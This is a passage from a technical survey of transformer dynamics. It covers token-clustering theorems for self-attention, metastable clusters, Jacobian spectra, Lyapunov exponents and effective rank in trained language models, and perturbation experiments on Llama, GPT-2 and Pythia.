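dφ/dt = −2 sin φ / (1 + e^{β(1 − cos φ)})

The angle always shrinks, but the speed depends strongly on β. Two tokens that start 90° apart come within 1° of each other after about 5 units of time if β = 1, 1,100 units if β = 10, and 12 million if β = 20.

Suppose four tokens start on a circle at 0°, 20°, 90° and 110°, with β = 10. The tokens in each pair are close enough to attract each other strongly, and after about 3 units of time they are only 1° apart, forming two clusters at about 10° and 100°. Each token then gives the other cluster a total weight of only 0.00005, so the clusters approach each other by about 0.005° per unit of time. They speed up as they get closer and merge after roughly 1,100 units.

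### Convergence to one cluster

*The Mean-Field Dynamics of Transformers* (Rigollet, 2026) surveys the main theorems. In three or more dimensions, any finite number of tokens will converge to a single point from almost every starting position, for any β ≥ 0. A later proof covers the circle.

The proof uses an energy, the average of e^{β x_i·x_j} over all pairs of tokens, divided by 2β. This energy rises along every trajectory, so its negative is a Lyapunov function and every trajectory settles at an equilibrium. Some equilibria have several clusters, such as two tokens at opposite points, but each of these has a direction in which a small disturbance grows. The set of starting positions that lead to them has zero volume.

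The attractor is the set of all states in which the tokens coincide, because no point on the sphere has a special role in the equations. Where the tokens meet depends on the input.

If all the tokens start in one open hemisphere, they converge exponentially. Random tokens almost surely satisfy this condition when there are no more tokens than dimensions. The tokens can still take a long time to merge. For 32 tokens at right angles to each other and β = 10, the common cosine ρ initially rises by only 0.00009 per unit of time. The gap 1 − ρ shrinks like e^{−2t} only near the end.

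The hemisphere theorem's rate gets worse as tokens are added, so it is of little use for very long sequences. In *Quantitative Clustering in Mean-Field Transformer Models*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025) study the mean-field limit, in which a probability density replaces the individual tokens. They drop the softmax denominator from the equation and assume that the initial density is square-integrable and has a nonzero mean. If β is below a threshold that depends on this density, the root-mean-square distance of the tokens from their meeting point is eventually at most a constant times e^{−t/100}, a bound that shrinks tenfold about every 230 units of time.

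The restriction to small β cannot be dropped entirely, because for β of 100 or more, Chen and colleagues construct an equilibrium of the mean-field equation that is not a single cluster.

### Long-lived groups of clusters

The two clusters in the four-token example are metastable, meaning they last a long time but not forever. Geshkovski, Koubbi and colleagues (2024) prove in *Dynamic metastability in the self-attention model* that this is typical of well-separated groups of tokens. Each group first contracts to a tight cluster in a time of order β. The clusters then stay almost still for a time of about e^{cβ}, for some constant c > 0, because the gradient of the energy is only of order e^{−cβ} when there are several clusters.

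The closest pair of clusters merges first. The time for two clusters at an angle φ to merge scales like e^{β(1 − cos φ)}, so with β = 10, clusters 60° apart merge about 150 times faster than clusters 90° apart. The energy rises in steps, with a long plateau before each merger. Calculations in one dimension suggest that the first long-lived state has on the order of √β clusters, up to logarithmic factors.

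These states matter more for real networks than the final one. If each layer counts as one unit of time, a 24-layer network brings the two clusters in the example only about 0.1° closer together. Even 100 layers, the top of Farid's usual range, is far short of the 1,100 units needed for them to merge. A theorem about unlimited depth correctly predicts that the clusters eventually merge, but they would still be separate at the output of a network this deep.

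GPT and Llama models delay the collapse further by normalising the input to attention while letting the residual stream grow. An update of fixed size turns a long vector less than a short one. Once the tokens are nearly aligned, their length grows in proportion to t, so the angle between them shrinks like 1/t instead of e^{−t}. Ignoring constants, these factors are 0.04 and 4 × 10^{−11} at t = 24.

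Width also helps to keep clusters apart. In *Clustered Attractor Manifolds and Dynamical Condensation in Self-Attention*, Gao, Yang and Chen (2026) let the dimension grow together with the number of tokens, N. The lifetime of small clusters then scales like

e^{β√N Δ} / (γN)

where Δ is 1 minus the largest cosine between two clusters, and γ is the step size. Their β multiplies √d times the cosine, so β = 1 is already a selective setting. With N = 1,024, β = 1, Δ = 0.8 and γ = 0.3, the formula gives about 400 million layers. If the number of tokens goes to infinity before the depth does, the clusters never merge. From an unstructured random start, however, clusters form only above a threshold value of β. Below it, the tokens collapse together.

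Longer contexts have the opposite effect, because many weakly weighted tokens can outweigh a few strongly weighted ones. Rigollet proves a theorem for a single attention layer whose n input tokens all have the same pairwise cosine similarity ρ. If β is below log n/(1 − ρ), the layer's outputs all point in the same direction as n goes to infinity. For ρ = 0.5, this threshold is about 14 for 1,000 tokens and 23 for 100,000. Some long-context models, including Qwen, multiply attention scores by a factor that grows like log n.

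### Random value matrices

An untrained transformer has independent random value matrices in each layer, not the identity. Fedorov and colleagues show that this adds a second possible outcome. In their stochastic limit, two tokens either merge or move to opposite points of the sphere. Merging always has positive probability. Ending at opposite points has positive probability exactly when

d − 2 < cosh(2β)

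For d = 1,024, this requires β above 3.8. Opposite points can persist because all the tokens in a layer share the same value matrix. If x_2 = −x_1, the two attention averages are also opposite, and they remain opposite after being multiplied by the matrix.

The theorem covers only two tokens with fixed query and key matrices. Simulations with more tokens in four dimensions also produced pairs of opposite clusters that lasted until the runs ended. But two opposite clusters lie on one line, so the matrix of token vectors has rank one, as it does when all the tokens coincide. Researchers call this loss of independent directions rank collapse. Random value matrices can therefore keep the tokens from forming a single cluster without preventing rank collapse.

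In a hybrid model with a fixed attraction between tokens and some random variation between layers, two tokens are certain to merge if the noise strength is below √2 e^{−β/2} and certain to separate if it is above. This threshold is 0.86 for β = 1 but only 0.0095 for β = 10, so little randomness may be needed to separate the tokens when β is large. Fedorov and colleagues also saw no metastable states in their simulations of random value matrices, and at large β the tokens settled much faster than without noise. The long lifetimes in the previous subsection may therefore depend on using the same value matrix at every layer.

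In a test of whether randomness matters in training, a 128-layer attention-only network reached higher accuracy on CIFAR-10 when its value matrices started as independent random matrices than when they started as the identity in every layer. This supports studying random initialisation, but the two starting points differ in many ways, so the result does not show that clustering caused the difference in accuracy.

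### Causal masking

With a causal mask, the first token attends only to itself, so its path depends only on the value matrix V. If V has distinct positive eigenvalues, the first token almost always converges to ξ, the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue, or to −ξ. In 2024, Karagodin, Polyanskiy and Rigollet proved that all tokens form one cluster if V is the identity. They conjectured that every later token also converges to ξ or −ξ if V has distinct positive eigenvalues.

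Two later papers test this conjecture. *Two-Clustering Regime of Token Dynamics in Causal Attention* (Nguyen, Do and colleagues, 2026) proves that once the earlier tokens have settled at ξ or −ξ, the next token keeps returning to that axis. The proof assumes that V is symmetric with fixed eigenvectors and that there is a limit to how much more strongly the attention scores favour other directions than ξ.

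Yi (2026), in *Attention Can Hold Tokens Apart*, disproves the conjecture in general. The simplest counterexample has two tokens in a plane. The value matrix multiplies the first coordinate by 8 and the second by 3, and the score between two tokens is 1.925 times the product of their second coordinates. The first token settles at (1, 0). The second can stay at (−0.8, 0.6), where its score with itself is 0.69 and its score with the first token is 0, giving weights of 2/3 and 1/3. Its attention output is

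(1/3)(8, 0) + (2/3)(−6.4, 1.8) = (−1.6, 1.2)

This is exactly twice the token's own vector, so the token does not turn. The position is also stable. If the token drifts towards (−1, 0), its score with itself falls and the first token pulls it back. If it drifts the other way, it attends more to itself, and the larger stretch of the first coordinate turns it back towards (−1, 0).

About 38% of random starts ended at this position or its mirror images. Another choice of scores gives three clusters at least 90° apart, and 20% of random starts ended with the tokens in three different directions. These clusters are attractors that never merge, and they persist in a discrete normalised update of any step size. If the largest eigenvalue is repeated, a token can leave its cluster along the extra dimension, and only a single cluster is stable.

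Yi's theorems assume one attention head, the same matrices at every depth, no MLP and no positional encoding, so they do not predict how many clusters a language model forms. They show that even in this simple setting, the value matrix alone does not determine the final clusters.

### A trained MLP

All these models use weights chosen in advance. *Training-Induced Escape from Token Clustering in a Mean-Field Formulation of Transformers* (Isobe, Inoue and Imaizumi, 2026) keeps attention fixed but trains an MLP at every depth. The training objective is a loss on the final distribution of tokens plus a penalty on the size of the MLP weights.

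The best strategy has three phases. Attention first gathers the tokens without help from the MLP, which can stay near zero. They then stay clustered through most of the depth. Near the end, the MLP pushes them to where the loss is low. An earlier push would be wasteful because attention would undo much of it before the output.

Let T be the total depth. For every large enough T, Isobe and colleagues prove that the energy gap between the tokens and the clustered state is at most

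C (e^{−at} + e^{−a(T−t)})

With C = 1, a = 0.2 and T = 80, the bound is 0.0007 halfway through and 0.37 five units before the end. Tokens can therefore leave the cluster late without violating the bound, but they need not. A separate theorem gives a lower bound on the escape after one step of gradient descent from the clustered state. This lower bound is zero if the loss is stationary there.

The theorems assume a small amount of independent noise on each token, an MLP that is linear in its trainable weights, and an initial state already biased towards a cluster. Simulations with 64 tokens on a circle produced the three phases, and greater depth lengthened the middle one. Isobe and colleagues did not test pretrained models, although they note that removing middle layers from such models often does little damage.

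A network can escape in this sense without recovering lost information. The loss depends only on the overall distribution of tokens, so it doesn't matter which token goes where. In one simulated task, the target only rewards turning the tokens' average towards a new direction, which a cluster can do without splitting. An MLP gives equal outputs for equal inputs, so it can separate two tokens only if some difference between them remains. In the basic model, a small gap between tokens shrinks by a factor of about 22,000 over 10 units of time, and low-precision arithmetic would lose it.

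### Tests on trained transformers

Pham, Nguyen The and colleagues (2025) compare a related theory with trained models in *Dynamical Properties of Tokens in Self-Attention and Effects of Positional Encoding*. Their equation has no normalisation, so tokens can shrink to zero or grow without limit. For a single token, the equation is dx/dt = Vᵀx, and the token shrinks if V = −I and grows if V = I. For several tokens, let W be the matrix that produces the attention scores and let A = W(Vᵀ)^{−1}. All tokens converge to zero if W is symmetric positive definite and A is symmetric negative definite. In simulations, most other combinations led to growth.

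They trained a 24-layer language model with weights constrained to satisfy one condition or the other. With the normalisation and MLPs removed, the token vectors shrank or grew from layer to layer as predicted. This confirms that the prediction can hold for discrete layers whose weights differ, but it doesn't show that ordinary training produces weights satisfying either condition, since the constraints imposed them here.

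Pham and colleagues tested their theory on GPT-2 without imposing constraints. When they removed its normalisation and MLPs, both the lengths of the token vectors and the distances between them grew exponentially with depth, in line with the theory. In the complete GPT-2, both increased in the early layers but then levelled off or fell, which they acknowledge departs from their predictions.

The weights provide little further support. In GPT-2 XL and Llama 2 13B, about half the eigenvalues of the symmetric parts of W and A were positive, which fits the growth regime. But a randomly initialised GPT-2 XL gave nearly the same percentages, so the test does not detect anything the model learned.

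These measurements also don't directly test the model on the sphere, which concerns directions. Two vectors of length 10 at an angle of 30° are 5.2 apart. If they grow to length 100 while the angle shrinks to 10°, they are 17 apart, even though their directions are closer. Two-dimensional plots of token paths in the later layers of the complete GPT-2 did show groups moving in similar ways. Rigollet reproduces more direct evidence from ALBERT, a language model that, unlike GPT-2, uses the same weights in every layer, as the theory assumes. The pairwise inner products of ALBERT's tokens moved towards 1 with depth.

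Pham and colleagues also measured how the constraints affect performance when normalisation and MLPs are present. The table gives averages over five training runs. Perplexity and bits per character measure prediction error on text, so lower values are better.

| Constraint | WikiText-103 perplexity | EnWik8 bits per character | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.37 | 1.331 | 71.80% |
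| Convergence | 33.05 | 1.350 | 71.34% |
| Mixed | 32.78 | 1.345 | 71.60% |
| Growth | 32.07 | 1.324 | 71.96% |

The convergence constraint performed worst on all three tasks, but it raised perplexity by only about 2%. If the tokens had collapsed to zero, the model could not have predicted text nearly as well as the baseline, so the other parts of the network must largely counteract the tendency the theory describes.

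### What clusters could explain

Clusters could make transformers easier to interpret by reducing many token vectors to a few shared ones. For example, if the words in a sentence that refer to the same person formed one cluster, a researcher could follow that cluster through the layers instead of each word. Rigollet also argues that a transformer can represent far more with several clusters than with a single cluster.

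If all the tokens collapsed to a single vector, too little information would remain for a language model. Ten unit vectors with 1,024 entries have 10,230 free parameters, while a single shared vector has 1,023. One vector might be enough to classify a whole text, much as recurrent networks stored the sentiment tally as a position along a line of attracting states. But a language model predicts a different next token at each position, and two positions with the same final vector would give the same prediction. A trained model therefore has to preserve enough of the differences between its tokens until the output.

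Clusters of tokens within one input also differ from the decision regions described at the start, which would each contain many different inputs. In the basic model, different inputs can converge to any point on the sphere, so their final locations do not sort them into a few categories. A value matrix with one leading eigenvector can pull tokens from every input to ξ or −ξ, which gives discrete categories but leaves each token with at most one bit of information.

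The GPT-2 plots do not show whether the groups have any meaning. A test would need to check whether tokens in a group share an identifiable property across many texts, and whether moving a token to another group changes the prediction accordingly.

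## Jacobians and Lyapunov exponents of trained language models

The theorems of the previous section describe simplified models of attention. Researchers can directly measure how a trained language model responds to tiny disturbances by computing each layer's Jacobian along a trajectory.

### Finite-time Lyapunov exponents

Let J_l be the Jacobian of layer l at the state that entered it. By the chain rule, a tiny disturbance δ_0 of the initial state becomes

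δ_T = J_T ⋯ J_2 J_1 δ_0

after T layers. The singular values s_1 ≥ s_2 ≥ … of this product are its stretching factors along a set of perpendicular directions. The finite-time Lyapunov exponents convert them to average rates per layer:

χ_i = (1/T) log s_i

For example, if the largest singular value after 24 layers is 11, the largest exponent is log(11)/24 ≈ 0.1. A small perturbation in the most sensitive direction grows by about 10.5% per layer on average.

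In the classical theory, the Lyapunov exponent is the limit of this rate as T goes to infinity. For systems whose statistics do not change over time, the limit exists for almost every starting point and does not depend on the norm. Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, point out that a transformer has finitely many layers, so there is no limit to take. The exponent therefore depends on the norm. If the measured growth of a disturbance differs by a factor of 10 between two norms, the exponents differ by 0.07 over 32 layers, but only by 0.0007 over 3,200. Each layer also has its own weights, so the average rate over 32 layers does not predict the growth across a 33rd. The classical theory fits better when a model repeats one block, as recurrent attention models do. Tomihari and Karakida report largest exponents of about 0.1 for such models in *Recurrent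 Self-Attention Dynamics*.

### Growth relative to the residual stream

The residual stream usually gets longer with depth. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) gives a simple reason, which is that L independent updates of length 1 add up to a length of about √L. If the updates all point in roughly the same direction, the length grows in proportion to L, which *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026) describes as possible early in training. After 24 layers, the length would be about 5 in the first case and up to 24 in the second.

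Attention and the MLP receive normalised inputs, so they respond to the size of a disturbance relative to the state. *Chaos in reason* (Jaca, Török and Benedek, 2026) shows that RMSNorm also removes the part of the disturbance along the state. If a disturbance grows 5-fold while the state grows 10-fold, the disturbance that reaches the next attention layer has halved, even though the raw exponent is positive. Subtracting the logarithm of the state's growth from the logarithm of the disturbance's growth gives a fair comparison.

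Even this correction has a weakness. Li (2026) notes in *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning* that in some models, a few coordinates are 1,000 to 10,000 times larger than typical ones. The length of the state then mostly reflects those coordinates.

Norm growth also changes the Jacobians. A residual layer has the Jacobian I + R. The term R comes from attention and the MLP, and it includes the division by the state's size. As the stream grows, R shrinks unless the weights compensate, and the layer's Jacobian approaches the identity. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) reports a matching pattern in Llama 3.1 70B. The updates become much smaller relative to the stream near the middle of the network and stay small until the last few layers.

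### Jacobian spectra of three language models

In *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, Fernando and Guitchounts computed full layer Jacobians for Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Gemma 4 E4B at the last token of 1,000 samples of Wikipedia text. They also analysed OLMo before training and partway through it. The untrained model has the same architecture with random weights, so any property that the trained model has and the untrained one lacks must come from training.

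They measured non-normality with the Henrici departure,

δ(J) = √(‖J‖_F² − Σ|λ_i|²) / ‖J‖_F

where ‖J‖_F² is the sum of the squared entries and the λ_i are the eigenvalues. It is 0 for a normal matrix and 0.99 for the two-by-two example [[−1, 10], [0, −1]] from an earlier section. In Llama, it fell from 0.91 in an early layer to 0.47 near the output. The growing share of the identity explains much of this trend. The ratio of R's size to that of the whole Jacobian fell from 0.96 to 0.52, while R itself stayed far from symmetric at every depth.

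About 98% of the eigenvalues came in complex pairs, which Fernando and Guitchounts interpret as rotation. This percentage is weak evidence that the model learned to rotate its states, because about 99% of the eigenvalues of a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix of independent Gaussian random numbers are also complex.

### Effective rank

Their most striking result concerns the product of all the layer Jacobians. To count how many directions matter in it, they convert the squared singular values to shares p_i = s_i²/Σs_j² and compute the effective rank,

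exp(−Σ p_i log p_i)

Four equal singular values give an effective rank of 4. The values 10, 1, 1 and 1 give only 1.2, because the first accounts for 97% of the sum of the squares. Other papers, including *Transforming Rank* (Everett, 2026), use the singular values without squaring them, which gives 2.2 in the second example. Figures from different papers may therefore not be comparable.

The effective rank of the full product was 6.7 out of 4,096 dimensions for Llama and 5.9 out of 2,560 for Gemma. For OLMo it fell from 326 before training to 42 afterwards, so training caused most of the loss of rank there. The actual fall may have been larger, because the calculation kept only the 512 largest singular values of OLMo's product. This limited the effective rank to at most 512, and 326 is fairly close to that limit.

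Multiplying matrices normally causes some loss of rank. If every layer shrinks one direction by 10% relative to another, that direction's relative size falls to 3% of its original value after 32 layers. Everett studied this effect in untrained networks with 48 feedforward blocks. Without skip connections (the identity paths around the blocks), the rank collapsed. With a skip connection around every fourth block, the rank fell within each group of blocks and partly recovered at each skip. Scaling down the blocks' outputs preserved more rank, but then most of the signal bypassed the blocks, and the network behaved more like an ensemble of shallow networks.

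To test whether non-normality causes the low rank in trained models, Fernando and Guitchounts rewrote each Jacobian as an upper triangular matrix by changing basis, with the eigenvalues on the diagonal and the non-normal part above it. They multiplied the non-normal part by 0, 1 or 2, left the eigenvalues unchanged, and recomputed the product of the Jacobians. As a control, they replaced the non-normal part with random numbers of the same total size.

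| Model | Removed | As trained | Doubled | Random replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 45.4 | 7.1 | 2.5 | 216 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 314 | 55.5 | 12.4 | 349 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 39.3 | 5.9 | 1.6 | – |

Removing the non-normal part raised the effective rank about sixfold in each model, and replacing it with random numbers of the same size raised the rank even more in the two models tested. The low rank therefore depends on how training arranged these entries. But an effective rank of 45 is still only about 1% of Llama's 4,096 dimensions, so non-normality does not explain all of the loss of rank.

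### Low rank is not robustness

Effective rank does not measure how strongly a network responds to disturbances, because multiplying every singular value by 1,000 leaves the rank unchanged. A low effective rank therefore does not show that the network ignores most disturbances.

Suppose a product has seven singular values of 10 and 4,089 of zero. A random disturbance has on average 7/4,096 of its squared length in the seven directions with nonzero singular values, so it shrinks to about 41% of its original length. An attacker who can compute the Jacobian would choose a disturbance along one of those directions, which would grow tenfold. The network therefore resists random noise much better than a deliberate attack.

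The experiment on non-normality suggests that strong amplification does occur. Restoring the non-normal part increased the overall size of the product by several orders of magnitude and lowered its effective rank, concentrating the stronger response in fewer directions.

These Jacobians also leave out important effects of attention. Fernando and Guitchounts passed each token's state through an isolated copy of the layer, with no other tokens present, which removes all influence between tokens. A lone token's attention weight on itself is always 1, whatever its score, so the softmax contributes nothing to the Jacobian. The Jacobians therefore omit the changes in attention weights that make attention so sensitive.

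### What averaging does to a Jacobian

The eigenvalues and the test of non-normality are based on Jacobians averaged over the 1,000 samples. An average Jacobian can behave unlike any of the Jacobians that went into it. If a layer multiplies a disturbance by 3 on one text and by −3 on another, both responses are strong but their average is zero. In four open language models, Ostrow and colleagues found that the largest singular value of an average Jacobian could differ greatly from those of the individual Jacobians.

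Averages are more useful for interpretability. The Jacobian lens, which Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic introduced in 2026, averages the Jacobian from a middle layer to the last one over many texts and later token positions, then uses the result to translate a hidden state into words. Ostrow and colleagues show that the lens's response to a unit direction v has length

a(v) · ρ_τ(v) · ρ_c(v)

Here a is the average size of the response, ρ_τ measures how consistent the response is across later tokens, and ρ_c measures how consistent it is across texts. In the example with 3 and −3, a is 3 and ρ_c is 0. The lens therefore finds directions with a large and consistent effect. It is suitable for finding concepts that the model uses in many contexts, but it can miss a dangerous sensitivity specific to one text.

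*Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* (2025) freezes the nonlinear parts of a network at their values for one input, which leaves a linear map that reproduces the output for that input. In the later layers of Llama, Gemma and Qwen models, the main directions of this map correspond to readable words, such as "bridge" and "Golden" for a text about a bridge. The map is not the network's true Jacobian. For example, if we write x² as x · x and freeze one factor at x = 3, we get the linear function 3x, which gives the correct output of 9 at x = 3 but has a slope of 3 instead of the true derivative, 6. The map's singular values therefore do not measure the network's sensitivity to disturbances.

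### How sensitivity changes during training

Farid studied two small language models, using eleven training checkpoints of Pythia-70M (6 layers) and six of Pythia-160M (12 layers). The Jacobians covered all 16 tokens of the context, so they included attention between tokens. Farid estimated the largest singular value of each layer's Jacobian and corrected it for the growth of the residual stream.

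Individual layers became much more sensitive. The corrected exponent, averaged over layers, rose from 0.75 to 2.32 in the smaller model and from 0.59 to 2.17 in the larger one. In the larger model, a typical layer's maximum relative stretching therefore increased from a factor of 1.8 to 8.8, and it was still rising at the last checkpoint.

The sensitivity of the whole network rose much less. In Pythia-70M, the exponent of the full product went from 0.87 to between 1.11 and 1.18, and in Pythia-160M from 0.45 to 0.58. Multiplying these exponents by the number of layers and exponentiating gives the maximum total stretching, which rose from about 200-fold to about 1,000-fold in both models. This total is not corrected for norm growth, so the relative stretching may be much smaller.

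Farid compares the two results with a coherence score, the logarithm of the total stretching divided by the sum of the logarithms of each layer's stretching. A score of 1 means that each layer's most stretched output direction lines up with the next layer's most sensitive input direction. During training, the score fell from 0.67 to 0.36 in the smaller model and from 0.52 to 0.22 in the larger one. Farid concludes that the expanding directions of successive layers became less aligned.

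The score can also fall without any change in alignment. Suppose one layer stretches the first coordinate by 4 and the second by 2, and the next layer does the reverse. Together they stretch each coordinate by 8, and the score is log 8/log 16 = 0.75. If the factors change to 8 and 1, the total is still 8, but the score falls to 0.5. The two layers' most stretched directions are at right angles in both cases. Training may therefore have concentrated each layer's stretching in fewer directions instead of turning the most stretched directions away from each other. Measuring the angles between these directions would show which happened.

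Either way, the result helps explain why multiplying layer norms gives such a loose bound. In Pythia-160M, the product of the separate layers' largest singular values would be roughly 5 × 10^13, while the measured total is about 1,000. This gap exists even at the inputs Farid measured, without allowing for worst-case inputs. The study used only eight prompts, and it is not known whether larger models follow the same pattern.

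### Why eigenvalues mislead for attention

In a causal language model, the attention weights form a lower triangular matrix A whose rows sum to 1. Its eigenvalues are therefore its diagonal entries, the attention weights from each token to itself. They don't show how the rest of each token's attention is distributed among earlier tokens.

Suppose each of 128 tokens attends only to the previous one, and the first attends to itself. Each application of the attention matrix moves information along by one position, so the differences between tokens disappear completely only after 127 applications. The matrix's eigenvalues are a single 1 and 127 zeros, which wrongly suggest that the differences vanish after one application.

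Li measured the size of this error in trained models. If attention acted alone, every token would eventually copy the first one, so Li subtracted the matrix P that describes this final state. Since AP = PA = P, the product of the matrices A − P describes exactly how the differences from the final state evolve. Li averaged the attention heads in each layer and compared the size of this product with an estimate from eigenvalues. As a control, Li shuffled the weights within each row among the positions that the causal mask allows.

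| Model | Measured size | Eigenvalue estimate | Ratio | Ratio after shuffling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 5.1 × 10^−4 | 1.8 × 10^−11 | 2.9 × 10^7 | 4.8 |
| Pythia-410M | 2.6 × 10^−11 | 3.5 × 10^−18 | 7.4 × 10^6 | 7.5 × 10^−4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 9.7 × 10^−22 | 7.5 × 10^−33 | 1.3 × 10^11 | 5.9 × 10^−8 |

The eigenvalues underestimate, by a factor of millions or more, how much of the differences survives. Li attributes this error to training because it is absent in the shuffled matrices, but shuffling removes the error only for GPT-2. For Llama, the shuffled matrices give an overestimate of seven orders of magnitude. Multiplying the norms of the matrices also fails, overestimating the surviving amount by 9 to 33 orders of magnitude.

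The calculation behind the table omits the MLPs, the value matrices and the skip connections, so its tiny values do not mean that information disappears in the actual models. When Li added skip connections for GPT-2, the measured size after 12 layers was 0.41, about 300 times the eigenvalue estimate.

Li also found that most heads, if applied repeatedly, would amplify disturbances less than their shuffled versions. These heads give much of their attention to the first token, which damps differences between the other tokens. Li tested this in Llama 3 8B by fixing three unusually large coordinates of the residual stream. Average attention to the first token fell from 0.675 to 0.049, and the Kreiss constant, a measure of possible amplification that equals 1 for a normal matrix that does not expand, rose from 1.4 to 7.4. This result supports a causal link in Llama 3 8B, but the intervention had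 no comparable effect in GPT-2 or Pythia. None of Li's measures predicted which heads a model needs most, and the study did not test whether amplification makes a model easier to attack.

### Claims of chaos in reasoning models

A system is chaotic if its trajectories stay bounded without settling into a cycle, but arbitrarily small differences between them grow exponentially. Jaca and colleagues report signs of chaos in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small model that writes out its reasoning. Most of their analysis treats each generated token, rather than each layer, as a time step. They slightly perturbed the embeddings of a prompt, had the model always choose the most likely next token, and compared the hidden states of the resulting runs.

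In about 90% of pairs, both runs produced the same tokens at first, and the distance between them sometimes shrank. Then one token differed, and the runs quickly separated. Exponential curves fitted these distances poorly, and Jaca and colleagues say they could not obtain a robust overall Lyapunov exponent.

The choice of a token can produce such a jump even if the network damps small disturbances. Suppose the top two tokens score 5.001 and 5.000. A disturbance that changes the difference by 0.002 can reverse their order, and the next input then changes completely. But if there are no exact ties, a small enough disturbance leaves every token in a text of fixed length unchanged. The experiment therefore shows that generation is sensitive to small disturbances, but not that arbitrarily small ones grow exponentially.

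When attention could reach only a window of recent tokens, the runs diverged almost immediately with a very short window and after a delay with a long one. Surprisingly, they never diverged with windows of intermediate length, because identical new tokens pushed the disturbed prompt out of the window before it could change which token the model chose.

The other evidence is indirect. Jaca and colleagues plotted the times at which a trajectory returned close to an earlier state. In the last layer, these plots contained many short diagonal lines, which appear when two stretches of a trajectory stay similar for a while and then separate. Chaotic systems produce such lines, but a text that reuses a phrase and then continues differently could produce them too. They also estimated the dimension of the set of hidden states, but the estimate depended on the choice of distance, and they treat it only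 as a sign of structure. Finally, attention and the MLP could each amplify some disturbances in every layer, but this does not imply chaos, since a stable non-normal system can also amplify a disturbance for a while.

Chaos is easier to define when generation doesn't involve selecting tokens. Farid describes work by Jones (2026) that feeds the average embedding of the predicted tokens back into the model, which makes generation a continuous map. Jones found both periodic orbits and chaos with positive finite-time Lyapunov exponents, depending on the temperature. Ordinary text generation, however, selects one token at each step and feeds that back instead.

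### Fitting a linear operator to a topic

A nonlinear system can become linear in the right coordinates. For positive x, the map x → x² is nonlinear, but it doubles log x, which is a linear operation. The Koopman operator generalises this idea by describing how functions of the state change from one step to the next. It is always linear but usually infinite-dimensional, so researchers approximate it with a finite matrix fitted to data.

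Kayal and Dashti (2026), in *Decoding Transformer Dynamics via Koopman Subspaces*, fitted such matrices to the hidden states of seven language models. They used 100 questions from each of the 57 subjects in MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark. For each subject, they fitted the single matrix K that best satisfies h_{l+1} ≈ K h_l over all questions and layers.

In Qwen2.5-3B, the fitted matrix predicted the next state with an average error of 18%. Much of this accuracy comes from the skip connections, which make successive states similar. On five subjects, copying the current state gave an error of 24.5%, compared with 19% for the matrix. In most middle layers, the matrix explained about 99% of the squared length of the next state, but the copying error of 24.5% already corresponds to 94% by the same formula.

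Kayal and Dashti then represented each subject by the 50 most important eigenvectors of its matrix. For 72% of subjects, the nearest neighbour by this measure belonged to the same broad category, such as science or the humanities, compared with 24% by chance. Machine learning was close to econometrics and computer security, and they suggest this may reflect similar quantitative reasoning.

Kayal and Dashti did not rule out a simpler explanation. The eigenvectors lie in the space spanned by the hidden states used for the fit. If the hidden states for history and physics questions occupy different parts of that space, the fits will produce different eigenvectors even if the model applies the same operation to both. Kayal and Dashti acknowledge that they did not compare their method with one that uses only the positions of the states. They also did not change the model along these directions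 to see whether its answers depend on them.

The fitted matrix does not measure stability either. For a function that rounds numbers to the nearest integer, the best-fitting line has a slope of about 1, but the derivative is 0 everywhere except at the half-integers, where the function jumps. A linear fit can therefore predict typical states well and still be wrong about the effect of a small disturbance.

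### Why sampled Jacobians do not certify an unseen input

An average Lyapunov exponent can hide the inputs that matter most for safety. Suppose a model stretches disturbances at most 2-fold on 999 inputs and 10,000-fold on one. The average exponent then corresponds to a stretching factor of at most 2.02, so the dangerous input has almost no effect on it.

Reporting the largest value in the sample is better, but still not a guarantee. If none of 1,000 randomly chosen inputs exceeds a threshold, we can conclude with 95% confidence that fewer than 0.3% of inputs from the same source exceed it. But an attacker does not choose inputs at random, and a model in use will receive texts from other sources. The most sensitive inputs may also be rare in ordinary data. Farid cites a study of simple classifiers by Storm and colleagues, who found that the largest exponents form ridges that separate the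 classes. A small change to an input on such a ridge can alter the decision.

Even for a sampled input, the Jacobian describes only the effect of infinitesimal disturbances. To certify a radius around that input, we also need a limit on how fast the Jacobian can change nearby. For example, if its norm is 5 at the input and provably changes by at most 100 per unit of distance, the norm is at most 6 within a distance of 0.01, so 6 is a valid local Lipschitz bound there. The limit of 100 must hold at every point within that distance, so no number of sampled Jacobians can establish it.

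## Perturbing and tracking the residual stream

A Jacobian describes the response to infinitesimal disturbances, so it can't show where a basin ends. In the cubic map from the first section, runs starting at 0.5 and 0.6 both converge to 1, and only a finite push past 0 sends a run to −1. To look for similar behaviour in a transformer, researchers record the hidden state at an early layer, displace it and run the remaining layers. They then plot the change in a later state or in the output against the size of the displacement. If the network has basins, the curve should stay nearly flat and then jump.

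Most of these experiments displace only the last token's vector. Many rotate it at constant length, because adding a vector would also change its length. A 40° rotation moves the tip of the vector by 68% of the vector's length, so these disturbances are far from infinitesimal.

### Displaced states in Llama 3.1 8B

Fernando and Guitchounts (2025), in *Transformer Dynamics*, tested whether displaced states return to their original path. They found the two directions in which the hidden states of 1,000 text samples varied most and laid a grid of points, typically 10 by 10, over the plane these directions span. They converted each point back to a full state of 4,096 numbers, inserted that state at layer 0, 7, 15, 23 or 31 while the model processed one short prompt, and then tracked its position in the plane.

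States inserted at layers 7, 15 and 23 moved back towards the undisturbed path. Those inserted at layer 0 often ended far from it, and those at layer 31 did even worse. The abstract places the "attractor-like dynamics" in the lower layers, but these results point to the middle of the network. The failure at layer 31 is unsurprising because the last layer leaves little opportunity for correction.

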